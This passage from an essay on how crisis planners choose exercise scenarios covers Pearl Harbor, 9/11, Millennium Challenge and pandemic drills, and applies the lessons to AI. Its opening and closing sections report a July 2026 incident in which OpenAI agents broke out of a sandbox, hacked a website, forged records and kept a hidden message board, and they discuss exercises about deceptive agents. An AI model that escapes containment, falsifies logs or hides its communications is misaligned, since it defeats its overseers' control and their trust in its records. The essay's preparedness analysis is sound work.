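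These changes mostly respond to the latest event, the July break-in. They came within months of it, and the American guidance and OpenAI's request both focus on the setting where it happened. If most agentic exercises in 2027 are about an agent that leaves a sandbox and hacks a website, organizers will have added one more familiar scenario and left most novel agentic failures unrehearsed.

There are some signs of a broader correction. California's lawmakers wrote deception into SB 53 almost a year before the break-in, so they weren't reacting to it. The American definition of a control incident includes failures outside computer security that have made few headlines. Narayan also said ministers were considering how to reduce AI risks that extend across organizations, and how organizations covered by the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could identify and report near misses. The bill concerns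 essential services such as health, energy and water.

Near-miss reports could do the most to widen the choice of scenarios. They would put many kinds of failure on official record before any caused a disaster, and planners could then use them while still following HSEEP. But the bill is still in the House of Lords, and the government has promised only to consider the idea.

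## What do Pearl Harbor and 9/11 show about failures of imagination?

Organizations may not prepare for an unfamiliar failure even after someone has documented it. The US government had information pointing to an attack before Japan struck Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941, and again before September 11, 2001. Before the 2001 attacks, military officers had even proposed rehearsing a similar scenario.

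### Signals, noise and expectations

On November 27, 1941, ten days before the attack on Hawaii, the Navy Department sent a "war warning". *Pearl Harbor Warnings*, from OLLI at George Mason University, reproduces the text. The department expected Japan to make an aggressive move within days, probably a landing in the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula or Borneo. The warning was right about these places, all of which Japan invaded that December, but it did not mention Hawaii.

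In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the RAND historian Roberta Wohlstetter argued that the government had plenty of information before the attack. "Never before have we had so complete an intelligence picture of the enemy," she wrote, as quoted in The New York Sun's *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94, Defense Analyst*. But the useful signs, which she called signals, were mixed with many more irrelevant or contradictory ones, which she called noise. Many signs, for example, pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. According to Stanford University Press' *Pearl Harbor*, the publisher's summary of the book, the relevant pieces were also scattered among several agencies, and bureaucracy and secrecy kept some of them from the people who needed them.

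Thomas Schelling's foreword put more emphasis on what officials expected. SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) quotes it at length. Schelling wrote that few governments had ever been more alert to an attack, but that this one "just expected wrong". It was so busy thinking through the obvious Japanese moves that it did not hedge against the one Japan made. He described the reasoning behind such mistakes as a chain:

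1. A possibility that planners have not seriously considered looks strange to them.
2. Because it looks strange, they think it is improbable.
3. Because they think it is improbable, they see no need to consider it seriously.

The reasoning Schelling described is circular, and its weak step is the second, which treats what looks strange as improbable. How strange an event looks depends partly on how much attention planners have already given it, and that attention is not evidence of how likely the event is. Experiments on the availability heuristic support the claim that individuals reason this way, but Schelling was describing a whole government, in which the planners who never consider a possibility may also decide what everyone else prepares for.

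Schelling did not think the attack on Pearl Harbor had been very improbable. War with the United States was a long shot for Japan, and once Japan had decided on war, attacking the American fleet was hardly reckless. The fleet was in Hawaii to deter Japan, and Schelling thought Americans had forgotten that a good deterrent can also be a superb target.

He concluded that the danger was "a routine obsession with a few dangers that may be familiar rather than likely". He had some sympathy for the planners, because they also had to deal with allies, rival military services and budget hearings, which all seem to require a few vivid, simplified dangers. A planner who has been defending a budget by describing one threat will find it hard to think about twenty others.

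Northridge's *Pearl Harbor*, an article the CIA has since declassified, offered other explanations, emphasizing national stereotypes and wishful thinking. If American officers simply underestimated Japan's abilities, a longer list of possible targets might not have helped, because they would have dismissed Hawaii anyway.

### What the 9/11 Commission meant by imagination

The 9/11 Commission found failures of four kinds, listing imagination first, followed by policy, capabilities and management. *Foresight—and Hindsight*, a chapter of its 2004 report, uses "imagination" for two different problems.

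One failure was underestimating the scale of the 9/11 attacks. Al Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans before then. Presidents Clinton and Bush both told the 9/11 Commission that they understood Osama bin Laden was dangerous, but the commissioners doubted that either had grasped how many people he might kill, or how soon. Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism adviser, had pressed harder than almost anyone for action, but a week before the attacks even he asked colleagues to imagine a strike that killed "hundreds" of Americans.

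The other problem was predicting the method of attack, and the government had several indications that terrorists might crash planes into buildings. In 1994 an Algerian group hijacked an airliner and may have meant to crash it into the Eiffel Tower. In 1995 a captured plotter told the Philippine authorities that he had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. In August 1998 the intelligence agencies received an unconfirmed report of a Libyan plot to fly an aircraft into the World Trade Center.

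A year later, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) included a "suicide hijacking operation" in a short list of scenarios. They judged it unlikely because al Qaeda wanted to free prisoners and a suicide attack would leave it nobody to bargain with. Their reasoning made sense if al Qaeda mainly wanted to bargain. The CIA could have questioned that assumption, but it wrote no assessments of possible hijackings.

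The Commission therefore concluded that the possibility was "imaginable, and imagined". What it called a failure of imagination was mostly a failure by institutions to develop an idea that some of their own people already had. Since Pearl Harbor, intelligence agencies had worked out a method for doing this. The Commission described four steps and found that, for aircraft used as weapons, nobody had taken any of them:

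1. **Work out how an enemy might attack.** The CIA's Counterterrorist Center never analyzed this for aircraft. The Commission believed that such an analysis would soon have shown that the terrorists needed someone who was willing to die and could fly a large jet.
2. **List the signs that would come first.** These might have included suspected terrorists taking flying lessons or trying to buy flight simulators.
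3. **Collect information on those signs.** Nobody had asked for it. In July 2001 an FBI report raised possible terrorist interest in flight training in Arizona, and in August the arrest of Zacarias Moussaoui, a suspicious student at a Minnesota flight school, reached the head of the CIA under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". Neither changed the warnings the government gave.
4. **Prepare defenses.** Neither intelligence nor aviation experts studied how well the whole system would cope with an aircraft under terrorist control. The Commission thought a serious study could have led to stronger cockpit doors and new training for crews.

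The agencies applied such methods in only one important case, al Qaeda's interest in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Officials already associated these weapons with mass killing.

The 9/11 Commission wanted the government to find a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination". It said this would take more than finding an expert who could think of aircraft as weapons. Imagining attacks and watching for signs of them had to become somebody's regular job, so that odd information would reach a person who was looking for it. OpenAI had a similar problem in June 2026, when staff found its agents' message board but the people in charge did not learn why it mattered.

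The government may not have had enough people to do this for every threat. The Counterterrorist Center had 30 to 40 analysts, and most of their work was about collecting information. In July 2001 it set up a branch for strategic assessment, but it struggled to fill the branch's roughly ten new positions, and the branch's chief didn't start until September 10.

### The scenario that planners rejected

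In April 2001, officers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which defends US and Canadian airspace, proposed a scenario in which terrorists hijack an airliner and fly it into the Pentagon. They wanted to include it in Positive Force, an exercise run by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but the planners turned it down.

The public learned of this three years later, when the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, released an e-mail that Terry Ropes had written a week after the attacks. Ropes was a special operations officer who had been on temporary assignment to NORAD. The Mail & Guardian's *‘Unrealistic’ war game pooh-poohed before 9/11* (2004) reported that he gave two reasons for the rejection, each from a different group. Officials then gave their own accounts. Some appeared in CBS News's *Military Mulled Terror Plane Drill*, and Bender (2004) quoted a Pentagon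 spokesman in the Boston Globe's *Pentagon crash ‘too unrealistic’*.

| Who gave the account | What the exercise was for | Why planners rejected the scenario | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terry Ropes | Objectives set by Pacific Command | Pacific Command thought it would draw attention from those objectives; Joint Staff officers called it "too unrealistic" | Mail & Guardian |
| NORAD | Keeping the government working after an attack | No reason given; planners rejected many others too | Mail & Guardian |
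| Barry Venable and other military officials | Leading the military if the Pentagon's operations centers were out of action | No reason given; one of several rejected proposals | CBS News |
| Dan Hetlage, Pentagon spokesman | Not stated | It would have become "a whole exercise in and of itself" and did not seem practicable | Bender |
| 9/11 Commission | Main focus on a war in Korea | Too much of a distraction, and too unrealistic | 9/11 Commission |

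The accounts of the exercise's purpose can probably be reconciled. The exercise could have been set during a war in Korea and included the loss of the Pentagon's operations centers as one of the problems to solve. A plane crash at the Pentagon would then have been a suitable way to disable those centers. The difficulty was more likely the events before the crash. Players would have had to find the plane, decide whether to shoot it down and get permission, which could easily have taken over an exercise about something else.

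This was a reasonable ground for leaving the scenario out of Positive Force, and FEMA's doctrine also puts the objectives before the scenario. But the scenario could still have been used in another exercise. The objection that it was "too unrealistic" was a judgment about the threat itself, so it would have counted against the scenario in any exercise. None of the accounts mentions an analysis behind that judgment, and the Commission found that the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had never done one.

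Danielle Brian, the watchdog group's director, overstated the rejection when she wrote to the Commission that the military had refused to heed concerns about hijacked airliners and had "prohibited NORAD from preparing" for what was now known to be a very likely attack (Brian, in *POGO letter to Hon. Thomas K. Kean*). The e-mail doesn't support the word "prohibited". Planners had declined to use one scenario in one exercise, and NORAD could rehearse hijackings in its own exercises and often did.

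### The drills that did take place

In the two years before the 9/11 attacks, NORAD held regional drills in which simulated hijackers meant to crash airliners into targets, including the World Trade Center. *Bush Administration's Misstatement of the Day* (Schakowsky, 2004), a congresswoman's press release, reprints a USA Today story by Steven Komarow and Tom Squitieri that describes the drills. In another drill, pilots carried out a mock shootdown over the Atlantic of a jet supposedly carrying chemical poisons. NORAD confirmed that the drills had taken place.

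Air defense officials had thought of the 9/11 attack and practiced against versions of it. Yet General Ralph Eberhart, NORAD's commander, told USA Today that the events of September 11 "were never anticipated or exercised". Both can be true, because the drills differed from the real attack in several ways.

Eberhart told Commission staff in 2004 that when NORAD considered aircraft as weapons, it always assumed they would come from outside the country, according to the staff's notes (National Archives, *Kevin's NORAD HQ notes*, 2004). NORAD had not considered that terrorists might fly the plane themselves, and it expected that an airline pilot would probably refuse to crash it. Some exercises had included a request for permission to shoot down a commercial aircraft, but the players always had plenty of time and the plane was broadcasting its position.

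The planes hijacked on September 11 took off from American airports, and some of the hijackers were trained pilots. The hijackers of the first plane switched off its transponder, the device that reports an aircraft's identity and altitude to air traffic controllers. NORAD's northeastern sector learned of the hijacking shortly before 8:38 a.m., about nine minutes before the plane hit the World Trade Center.

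The official procedure was similarly meant for a hijacking that would end with a landing and negotiations. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 17*, the FAA would ask the Pentagon for a fighter escort, which needed approval from the office of the secretary of defense. The fighter would then discreetly follow five miles behind the hijacked plane.

Miles Kara, a former 9/11 Commission staff member, has studied recordings from the northeastern sector. The sector was in the middle of an exercise called Vigilant Guardian when the attacks began. On his blog, oredigger61's *9-11*, Kara describes some of the previous week's simulated events, including a Cuban airliner whose hijackers wanted political asylum, a bomb threat over New York, and a rogue fighter pilot who had shot down his wingman. None resembled the attacks. The sector's staff repeatedly practiced sending fighters to a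 target and did it well, but they always had the target on their screens. They also never practiced with the FAA's national command center. Kara says that the head of operations there and the commander of the northeastern sector each did not know the other existed.

The sources disagree about how realistic the hijacking drills were. NORAD said it had used many types of civilian and military aircraft to simulate hijacked planes. In an earlier post (oredigger61's *9-11*, 2009), Kara called the hijackings in NORAD's exercises notional, meaning that they existed only on paper. He may have been describing the large exercises, while NORAD was describing regional drills. He concluded that NORAD's exercises had not prepared it for the morning of 9/11, although Vigilant Guardian helped because key staff were already at their posts.

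One exercise, Amalgam Virgo 02, came closer. It included a Delta airliner "hijacked" on a flight from Utah, so the threat began inside the country. Planning was under way before the attacks, but the exercise took place in June 2002, with about 1,500 people, according to *NORAD-Sponsored Exercise Prepares For Worst-Case Scenarios* (Gilmore, 2002). In the 2001 edition, the threat had been a cruise missile launched from a barge. Eberhart told the Commission's staff that NORAD considered cruise missiles the threat it was least prepared for, and that it had held several exercises to draw attention to them. NORAD was therefore willing to rehearse a threat that had never materialized, at least when the threat looked like a newer version of the Soviet bombers it was created to stop.

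The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, had planned a drill for 9 a.m. on September 11 in which a plane hit its headquarters near Washington. UPI (2002) reported that the imagined plane was a small corporate jet with mechanical trouble. The agency called the timing a strange coincidence, and it probably was. An evacuation drill doesn't require planners to think of terrorism, because employees leave the building the same way whatever caused the crash.

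NORAD's drills suggest that scenario selection bias can also affect the details within a scenario. Its planners combined an unusual threat with familiar conditions: a foreign departure, an unwilling pilot, a visible target and time to decide. An exercise on AI agents could have the same flaw. It might feature an agent that breaks its limits, but if the players know from the start whose agent it is and can trust every log, they will miss the problems OpenAI had in July 2026.

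### An exercise with the right scenario and no result

A well-chosen scenario can still achieve little. In 1998 Clarke ran a tabletop exercise in which terrorists seized a Learjet in Atlanta, loaded it with explosives and flew it toward Washington. Unlike NORAD's imagined planes, this one took off inside the country. Clarke asked officials from the Pentagon, the FAA and the Secret Service what they could do. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters from Langley Air Force Base in Virginia, but they would need rules from the president on when to shoot and had no mechanism for getting them. The Commission found that the exercise ended without a clear solution.

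Three years later, on September 11, Vice President Cheney authorized a shootdown, but the last hijacked plane had already crashed. Eberhart recalled asking for more specific instructions and telling his forces that he still wanted to see a hostile act or hostile intent. The 1998 exercise might have been more useful if an after-action report had assigned someone to create the missing mechanism by a set deadline. That would not necessarily have saved any of the targets, since NORAD could not find most of the planes in time.

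### Millennium Challenge 2002

Sometimes an unfamiliar event happens during the exercise, and the organizers have to decide how to respond. In the summer of 2002, US Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge, a war game that combined computer simulation with live troops. It cost about $250 million and involved more than 13,000 people. The command wanted to test new ways of fighting in an imaginary war against a Persian Gulf state.

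Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps general, led the opposing side. He expected the Americans to intercept his communications, so he sent orders by motorcycle messenger. He also expected them to attack, so he struck first, with missiles and swarms of small boats, and sank much of the American fleet in the simulation. The controllers restored the ships and continued. Van Riper complained that they then told him where to put his air defenses and stopped him from firing at aircraft bringing in troops. He gave up command partway through and said the organizers had scripted the rest so their new methods would appear to work.

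General William Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, denied that the game was rigged. Its organizers said it was an experiment with many parts and that live troops had to practice landings on a fixed schedule. General Peter Pace, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked whether it would have been better to end the game after the first defeat and learn nothing from the remaining days. But the command acknowledged in its final report that the controllers had restricted the opposing side so much that the ending was scripted.

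Pace had a good case for restoring the fleet, because thousands of people had come to practice other things and the lesson of the first attack was already clear. The later restrictions are harder to defend if the command also wanted to claim that it had tested its methods against a free opponent. Like the planners of Positive Force, the organizers had objectives that a surprise would have disrupted. They could have met those objectives and still recorded the loss of the fleet as a main finding that needed its own follow-up.

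### How much is hindsight?

All these cases are well known because something went badly wrong or caused a public argument, which makes it easy to judge the planners unfairly. Wohlstetter (1965), in *Cuba and Pearl Harbor*, compared people who look back on a disaster to someone who reads the last page of a detective story first and then finds the clues easily. She warned that as memories of the noise fade, the true signals stand out more clearly than they did at the time.

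The 9/11 Commission quoted her on this point, and Clarke's testimony illustrates it. He said that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens or even hundreds of thousands of terrorist threats. The same problem affects the NORAD proposal. Suppose planners receive 50 ideas a year and can use four. If one of the 46 they reject later comes true, the match is weak evidence of how well they chose. NORAD said planners had rejected many other scenarios for the exercise, but the public accounts do not describe them. Without the full list, nobody can tell whether the Pentagon scenario stood out in April 2001.

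The political scientist Richard Betts made a broader objection in *Analysis, War, and Decision: Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable* (1978). He argued that the worst mistakes usually come from the leaders who use intelligence rather than those who collect it, and that reorganizing agencies cannot remove the ambiguity those leaders face. Remedies also have drawbacks. If analysts give warnings more readily, they will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms, and leaders will gradually stop listening. If an official's job is to warn of unlikely dangers, the warnings can become a ritual that everyone ignores. Betts thought governments could make modest improvements but would have to live with some disasters.

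His argument is a serious problem for the Commission's proposal, because once imagination becomes routine, staff may produce a yearly list of strange scenarios that nobody reads. The argument is weaker against exercises, since a false alarm in an exercise takes some staff time and money but doesn't require anyone to mobilize an army or ground planes. Too many far-fetched exercises could still make senior people stop attending.

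Neither objection excuses rejecting a scenario without examining it. The Joint Staff cannot fairly be blamed for not knowing what was coming, but it is reasonable to ask why they thought the scenario unrealistic. By April 2001, the government had the reports from 1994, 1995 and 1998, and the FAA had put suicide hijacking on a short list. An analysis might have led to the same rejection, but later planners could then have checked its assumptions, such as the belief that hijackers want to negotiate.

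Some lessons also don't depend on guessing the right attack. Clarke's exercise had the wrong aircraft and departure city, but it exposed a missing procedure that the government would need in almost any hijacking of this kind. Wohlstetter similarly concluded from Pearl Harbor that no intelligence system would ever provide certainty, so plans had to work without it.

Betts's pessimism may apply less to AI companies than to intelligence agencies. Japan and al Qaeda hid their plans on their own territory, whereas OpenAI could search the systems its agents ran on, even if some of the records there were forged. OpenAI could also rerun a test under different conditions, as it later did with GPT-6 Astra, while US officials in 1941 had no way to run such tests on the Japanese navy.

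## What did pandemic exercises prepare governments for?

An exercise program can fail because its organizers choose the wrong scenario, or because nobody acts on the weaknesses a good scenario exposes. Richard Clarke's 1998 Learjet exercise failed for the second reason. Governments rehearsed pandemics many times before Covid-19, and their programs failed in both ways. Many of the results are now public through a British inquiry and an American freedom-of-information request.

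### Britain's influenza exercises

In early 2007 more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom took part in Winter Willow, an influenza pandemic exercise. It began with a national tabletop exercise on January 30. A full national exercise followed over several days in February, in a scenario where the virus was already widespread in the country. The organizers found that demand for masks and antibiotics would surge, and recommended further discussion of a national stockpile, according to Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*. Baroness Hallett chairs the public inquiry into the Covid-19 pandemic, and her first report covers how well the country had prepared.

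Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, was also about influenza. It involved more than 950 people, including staff from 13 government departments, the health services and six prisons. They worked through four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. The scenario began in the seventh week of a pandemic that was affecting up to half the population and causing 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths.

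The exercise started in week seven, which suited its aim of putting hospitals, care homes and mortuaries under strain. But this gave the players no chance to stop or slow the virus early on.

Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) concluded that the country's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic. It also found that some organizations were planning in isolation and that the national plan was spread across a 2011 strategy and at least eight other documents.

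Cygnus did lead to some changes. During the exercise, officials asked Jeremy Hunt, then the health secretary, to approve emptying every intensive care bed in the country, arguing that this would save more lives overall. He refused, and officials later wrote new protocols for making such decisions. They might never have learned from a written plan that a minister would refuse.

### How one worst case stood for every pandemic

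British planners group similar risks together and represent each group with a "reasonable worst case", the most severe version they consider likely enough to plan for. Its consequences also have to be representative of the group. This saves planners from writing a separate scenario for every possible emergency, since hospitals that can cope with the worst plausible influenza should also cope with a milder one.

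Officials used two of these scenarios for infectious diseases: pandemic influenza and an "emerging infectious disease", which the Department of Health modeled on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03. Hallett gives the figures from three national risk assessments.

| Year | Influenza: deaths | Influenza: people ill | Emerging disease: deaths | Emerging disease: people ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
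| 2016 | 750,000 | Half the population | 101–1,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |

By June 2023 the UK had recorded more than 225,000 deaths involving Covid-19, over a thousand times as many as in the 2019 scenario for a new disease but far fewer than in the influenza scenario. The influenza scenario was therefore severe enough, but planners made weak assumptions about the response.

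The exercises assumed that nobody could stop an influenza pandemic. The UK's only pandemic strategy, from 2011, treated containing a new virus as almost certainly impossible. Under its assumptions, half the population would fall ill and 2.5% of those people would die without effective treatment. In a population of 67 million, that is 837,500 deaths (67,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.025). The strategy was mostly about coping with those deaths.

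For the emerging disease, by contrast, planners assumed that basic contact tracing would keep the outbreak small. Neither scenario made anyone consider what to do about a disease like Covid-19, which spread too far for the existing tracing teams but could still be slowed.

As a result, no exercise in any of the UK's four nations rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory social distancing or a lockdown. When Public Health England called an outbreak of a dangerous new disease "large scale", it meant a few hundred cases. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the inquiry that the government had improvised lockdown, without guidelines for when to use it.

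The Treasury had no plan for lockdown either. Officials later estimated that GDP fell by 25% between February and April 2020, partly because of lockdown, and noted that the risk assessments had not covered this. An exercise that leaves out an emergency measure will also miss its side effects, which can cause another emergency.

There were good reasons to put influenza first. Experts across the Western world considered it the greatest large-scale health threat, and Hallett agrees that it still is. Officials put the chance of a pandemic at 3% a year, based on three in the twentieth century. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning unit, said it did not have the capacity to work through several pandemic scenarios. Hallett accepts that nobody could reasonably have expected the UK to be fully prepared for Covid-19. But she argues that a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable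 after SARS and MERS, both caused by coronaviruses.

The department's scientific advisers had also been more cautious than the table and the figure of 200 deaths suggest. They considered another outbreak like SARS probable, but said they could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that. In 2010, Deirdre Hine had reported unease that people might read a reasonable worst case as a prediction. Such scenarios may also have caused trouble during the pandemic. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports former cabinet secretary Mark Sedwill as saying that the government acted slowly at first because it focused too much on how likely the worst case was.

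### Why few people questioned the choice

Many witnesses blamed groupthink, the tendency of people in a group to think about the same things in the same way. They included the former prime minister David Cameron, Hunt and two chief medical officers for England. Two other witnesses rejected the explanation. Hallett thinks groupthink was partly to blame, but points out that the word describes an outcome without explaining how it came about.

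The way officials commissioned scientific advice helps explain why planning focused on influenza. Wendy Barclay, a virologist on the government's advisory group for new respiratory viruses, said tasks from ministers and officials filled the group's agenda and left no time to consider the unexpected. The chair of the vaccination committee could not recall the department asking it to consider any pandemic other than influenza.

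Jonathan Van-Tam, who had chaired Barclay's group, defended this arrangement and said an advisory committee should keep to its brief. That is reasonable as long as somebody else checks whether the brief is too narrow, but Hallett found that nobody had that job between emergencies.

These scientists were in a similar position to the mechanics shown an incomplete fault tree. They knew that coronaviruses were dangerous, but most of the questions they faced were about something else. In 2019 an international index of health security ranked the UK second in the world, which probably made the problem harder to see.

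### The coronavirus exercise with no follow-up

The UK had rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak eight months before Cygnus. Exercise Alice, in February 2016, was a tabletop exercise about MERS, which kills a much larger share of its patients than Covid-19 does. In the scenario, three patients arrived in hospital, and the outbreak grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 possible contacts.

The participants asked how South Korea had handled its own MERS outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. They discussed using hotels for isolation and whether isolation should be compulsory. The exercise ended with 12 actions, including these:

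- developing a test for MERS, with a plan to scale up capacity
- writing a briefing paper on South Korea's experience
- comparing the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation

The Department of Health was supposed to assign the actions but never did. Its top official later said that some of them had been partly carried out. Nobody finished the quarantine plan or the paper on South Korea. The organization that represents local councils did not learn about Alice until autumn 2022.

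Some of these lessons were already 13 years old. In June 2003, participants in Exercise Shipshape, which dealt with SARS, had stressed the importance of contact tracing, quarantine, health checks at borders and protective equipment. Governments in the UK therefore had several warnings about what a coronavirus outbreak would require, although none of the exercises had covered one on the scale of a pandemic.

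Cygnus got much more attention. In February 2017 a committee of ministers, chaired by the prime minister, agreed that officials should plan for pandemics with various characteristics, look at more radical ways of controlling transmission, and consider encouraging people without essential jobs to stay at home. A new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board then drew up a work plan that left out all three.

The board was short of staff by August 2017, and by April 2018 its deadline had slipped by a year. Planning for a no-deal Brexit then took priority. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, and the committee of ministers never met again.

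Officials traced what had happened to each of Cygnus's 22 lessons in a document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). By Hallett's count, 14 were still incomplete in June 2020. The government said in the Department of Health and Social Care's *Annex A about Exercise Cygnus* that it had accepted every recommendation and that actions on all 22 had been "taken forward", which could also be true of unfinished actions.

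Brexit planning is only a partial excuse for the delays, since the pandemic work was already late when Brexit planning began. The planning also left the government with about 15,000 extra staff, whom it could move to the pandemic response, and a better understanding of the supply of medicines.

### American exercises with closer scenarios

From August 13 to 16, 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran Crimson Contagion, a functional exercise about a new strain of bird flu that spread easily between people. Participants included 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and the White House National Security Council. According to HuffPost, the imagined outbreak began in China, tourists spread it, and 110 million Americans were expected to fall ill.

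Covid-19 isn't influenza, but several of the weaknesses in HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) would matter in any severe respiratory pandemic:

- HHS was supposed to lead the federal response but had no way to assign tasks to other departments.
- It would immediately need more than $10 billion in new funding for vaccines and other supplies.
- American factories could not make enough masks, vaccines or needles, and imports would not fill the gap.
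- States were unsure how to request supplies, and closed schools at different times, which caused confusion.

The exercise also covered social distancing and remote work, which shows that an influenza scenario can include measures to slow the disease, although Cygnus excluded them.

HuffPost, citing The New York Times, said the Trump administration did little about many of the exercise's lessons. But Robert Kadlec, who directed the exercise, signed the introduction to the report on December 9, 2019, weeks before doctors in Wuhan detected the first cluster of Covid-19 cases. That left too little time to build mask factories, though the government might have settled who could assign tasks to whom, since HHS had already made progress on this during the exercise.

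Clade X allowed more time for follow-up. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X pandemic exercise highlights policies needed* (2018) describes the center's one-day tabletop exercise in Washington on May 15, 2018. Ten prominent people from national security and public health played US leaders facing a new respiratory virus. In the scenario, a fringe group had engineered the virus to reduce the human population, and within a year it had killed 150 million people, including 15 million Americans.

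The center's six recommendations included the ability to produce vaccines for new diseases within months, a stronger public health system and a national plan for using all of the country's healthcare resources in a catastrophe. The center later repeated the exercise with players including three members of Congress, according to CSIS's *Clade X pandemic simulation exercise*.

Fifteen months after Clade X, Crimson Contagion exposed gaps in some of the same areas, including producing vaccines and coordinating the response. That suggests slow progress, although two of the goals would have taken years to reach under any government. The center also had no authority over the officials it advised, so nobody had to respond to its recommendations.

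Event 201 had the scenario closest to COVID-19. The same center held it in New York on October 18, 2019, with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation. Fifteen leaders from business, government and public health responded to a fictional new coronavirus that had passed from pigs to people in Brazil and killed 65 million people in 18 months. The organizers called for closer cooperation between governments and companies on medical supplies, trade and false information. The real pandemic began about ten weeks later, too soon for the exercise to show much about whether governments follow up on a good scenario.

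### Which failure did more harm?

If British officials had acted on every lesson from Cygnus by January 2020, hospitals and care homes would have had better plans for a surge in patients. But the country would still have had no system for mass testing and contact tracing, because Cygnus did not deal with them. This supports the view that the scenario was the problem.

The actions from Exercise Alice would have helped more with Covid-19. British officials would have had a plan for expanding testing, a study of South Korea's methods and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. South Korea did similar work after its MERS outbreak. It added hospital capacity and organized public and private laboratories to expand testing quickly, which helped it find and isolate Covid-19 cases early. However, it was responding to a real outbreak and might have done less after an exercise. British officials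 might also have taken "scale up" to mean hundreds of tests rather than hundreds of thousands.

Poor follow-through also helps explain why the range of scenarios stayed narrow. Ministers asked for a wider range in February 2017, but officials left it out of the work plan.

The choice of worst case probably also affected whether governments acted on the results. Cygnus simulated the emergency that the government ranked as its greatest risk, and ministers created a board to act on its findings. Alice simulated a disease that officials expected to infect a few thousand people at most, and nobody was assigned the actions that came out of it. An organization that rates a failure as minor may rehearse it and still do nothing about the results.

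Matt Hancock, health secretary from July 2018, gave the inquiry a third explanation. He said that preparing for influenza instead of a coronavirus was a much smaller mistake than assuming that nobody could stop the disease. Hancock had an interest in blaming a doctrine he inherited, and Hallett points out that he left the strategy in place until the pandemic struck. But Crimson Contagion supports his view, since its organizers also chose influenza and still included measures to slow the disease.

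Poor follow-through was probably a larger fault in Britain than the narrow choice of scenarios, which it partly caused. It also caused the loss of lessons from Alice and most of the unfinished work from Cygnus. The American evidence points to the same fault but is weaker, because the most relevant exercises took place so late. Adding more novel scenarios to the British program would not have been enough, and might only have produced more reports whose lessons were lost, like the one on Alice.

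### What changed after Covid-19

Hallett recommended that governments assess several scenarios for each risk and hold a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. She wants them to publish the findings within three months of each exercise and a plan of action within six. She also wants outside experts to challenge the planning of exercises.

Exercise Pegasus, in the autumn of 2025, was the first big test of the new approach. The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium* says that seventeen local emergency partnerships had already reported inconsistent guidance and a shortage of resources in a smaller exercise, Solaris, and that the organizers used their feedback to help design the Pegasus scenario. Pegasus involved every government department, the devolved governments and local partnerships, according to HefmA's *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy*.

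The scenario involved a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. According to a ministerial statement carried by Parallel Parliament (2025), the three main days covered emergence (September 18), containment (October 9) and mitigation (October 30). Players could therefore try to stop the disease before it spread, which they could not do in Cygnus. The government planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for 2026.

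In the same statement, also published as UK Parliament's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025), ministers said the lessons from this one disease would apply to a range of diseases and routes of transmission. That may be true, but officials had made a similar claim for the 2011 influenza strategy, which they described as "ready for flu, ready for anything". The response plans look like a better safeguard. NHS England's *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus* describes work on plans for different routes of transmission, starting with diseases that spread through the air. Grouping diseases this way is more useful than grouping them by virus, because how a disease spreads largely determines which measures can stop it.

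By late March 2026 the government had replaced the 2011 strategy, as VODG's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026) noted. The new strategy has about £1 billion of investment behind it and draws on early findings from Pegasus. In its *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, the Department of Health and Social Care promised the full findings for winter 2026, more than a year after the last of the exercise's three main days, although Hallett's deadline was three months. The government could argue that the exercise ends only with the recovery phase, but local planners have still had to wait.

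Follow-through has improved somewhat. The UK Health Security Agency now reports to its advisory board each year on what it has done about lessons from incidents and exercises (UKHSA, 2025). A yearly review like this would probably have revealed that nobody was responsible for the actions from Alice. The Scottish Government (2026) lists taking part in Pegasus as its action on the recommendation for regular exercises. But holding the exercise was never the difficult part, so the better test will be how many of Pegasus's lessons have still not been fully acted on in 2028.

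### How far the comparison holds for AI

A government planning for AI could easily repeat the mistake made with the reasonable worst case. Suppose its severe scenario is a huge AI-assisted cyberattack by a hostile state, and it treats misbehaving agents as a minor problem that a company can solve by switching them off. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would fall between the two, because no hostile state was involved, but the harm reached several companies and OpenAI could not stop its agents quickly.

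Such gaps might be easier to see if planners grouped AI failures by the response they need, much as NHS England groups diseases by how they spread. For example, planners could separate failures in which they can trust the system's records from those in which they can't.

An exercise about a deceptive AI agent needs follow-up as much as one about MERS does. A more original scenario will make little difference if nobody has the authority and money to act on the results.

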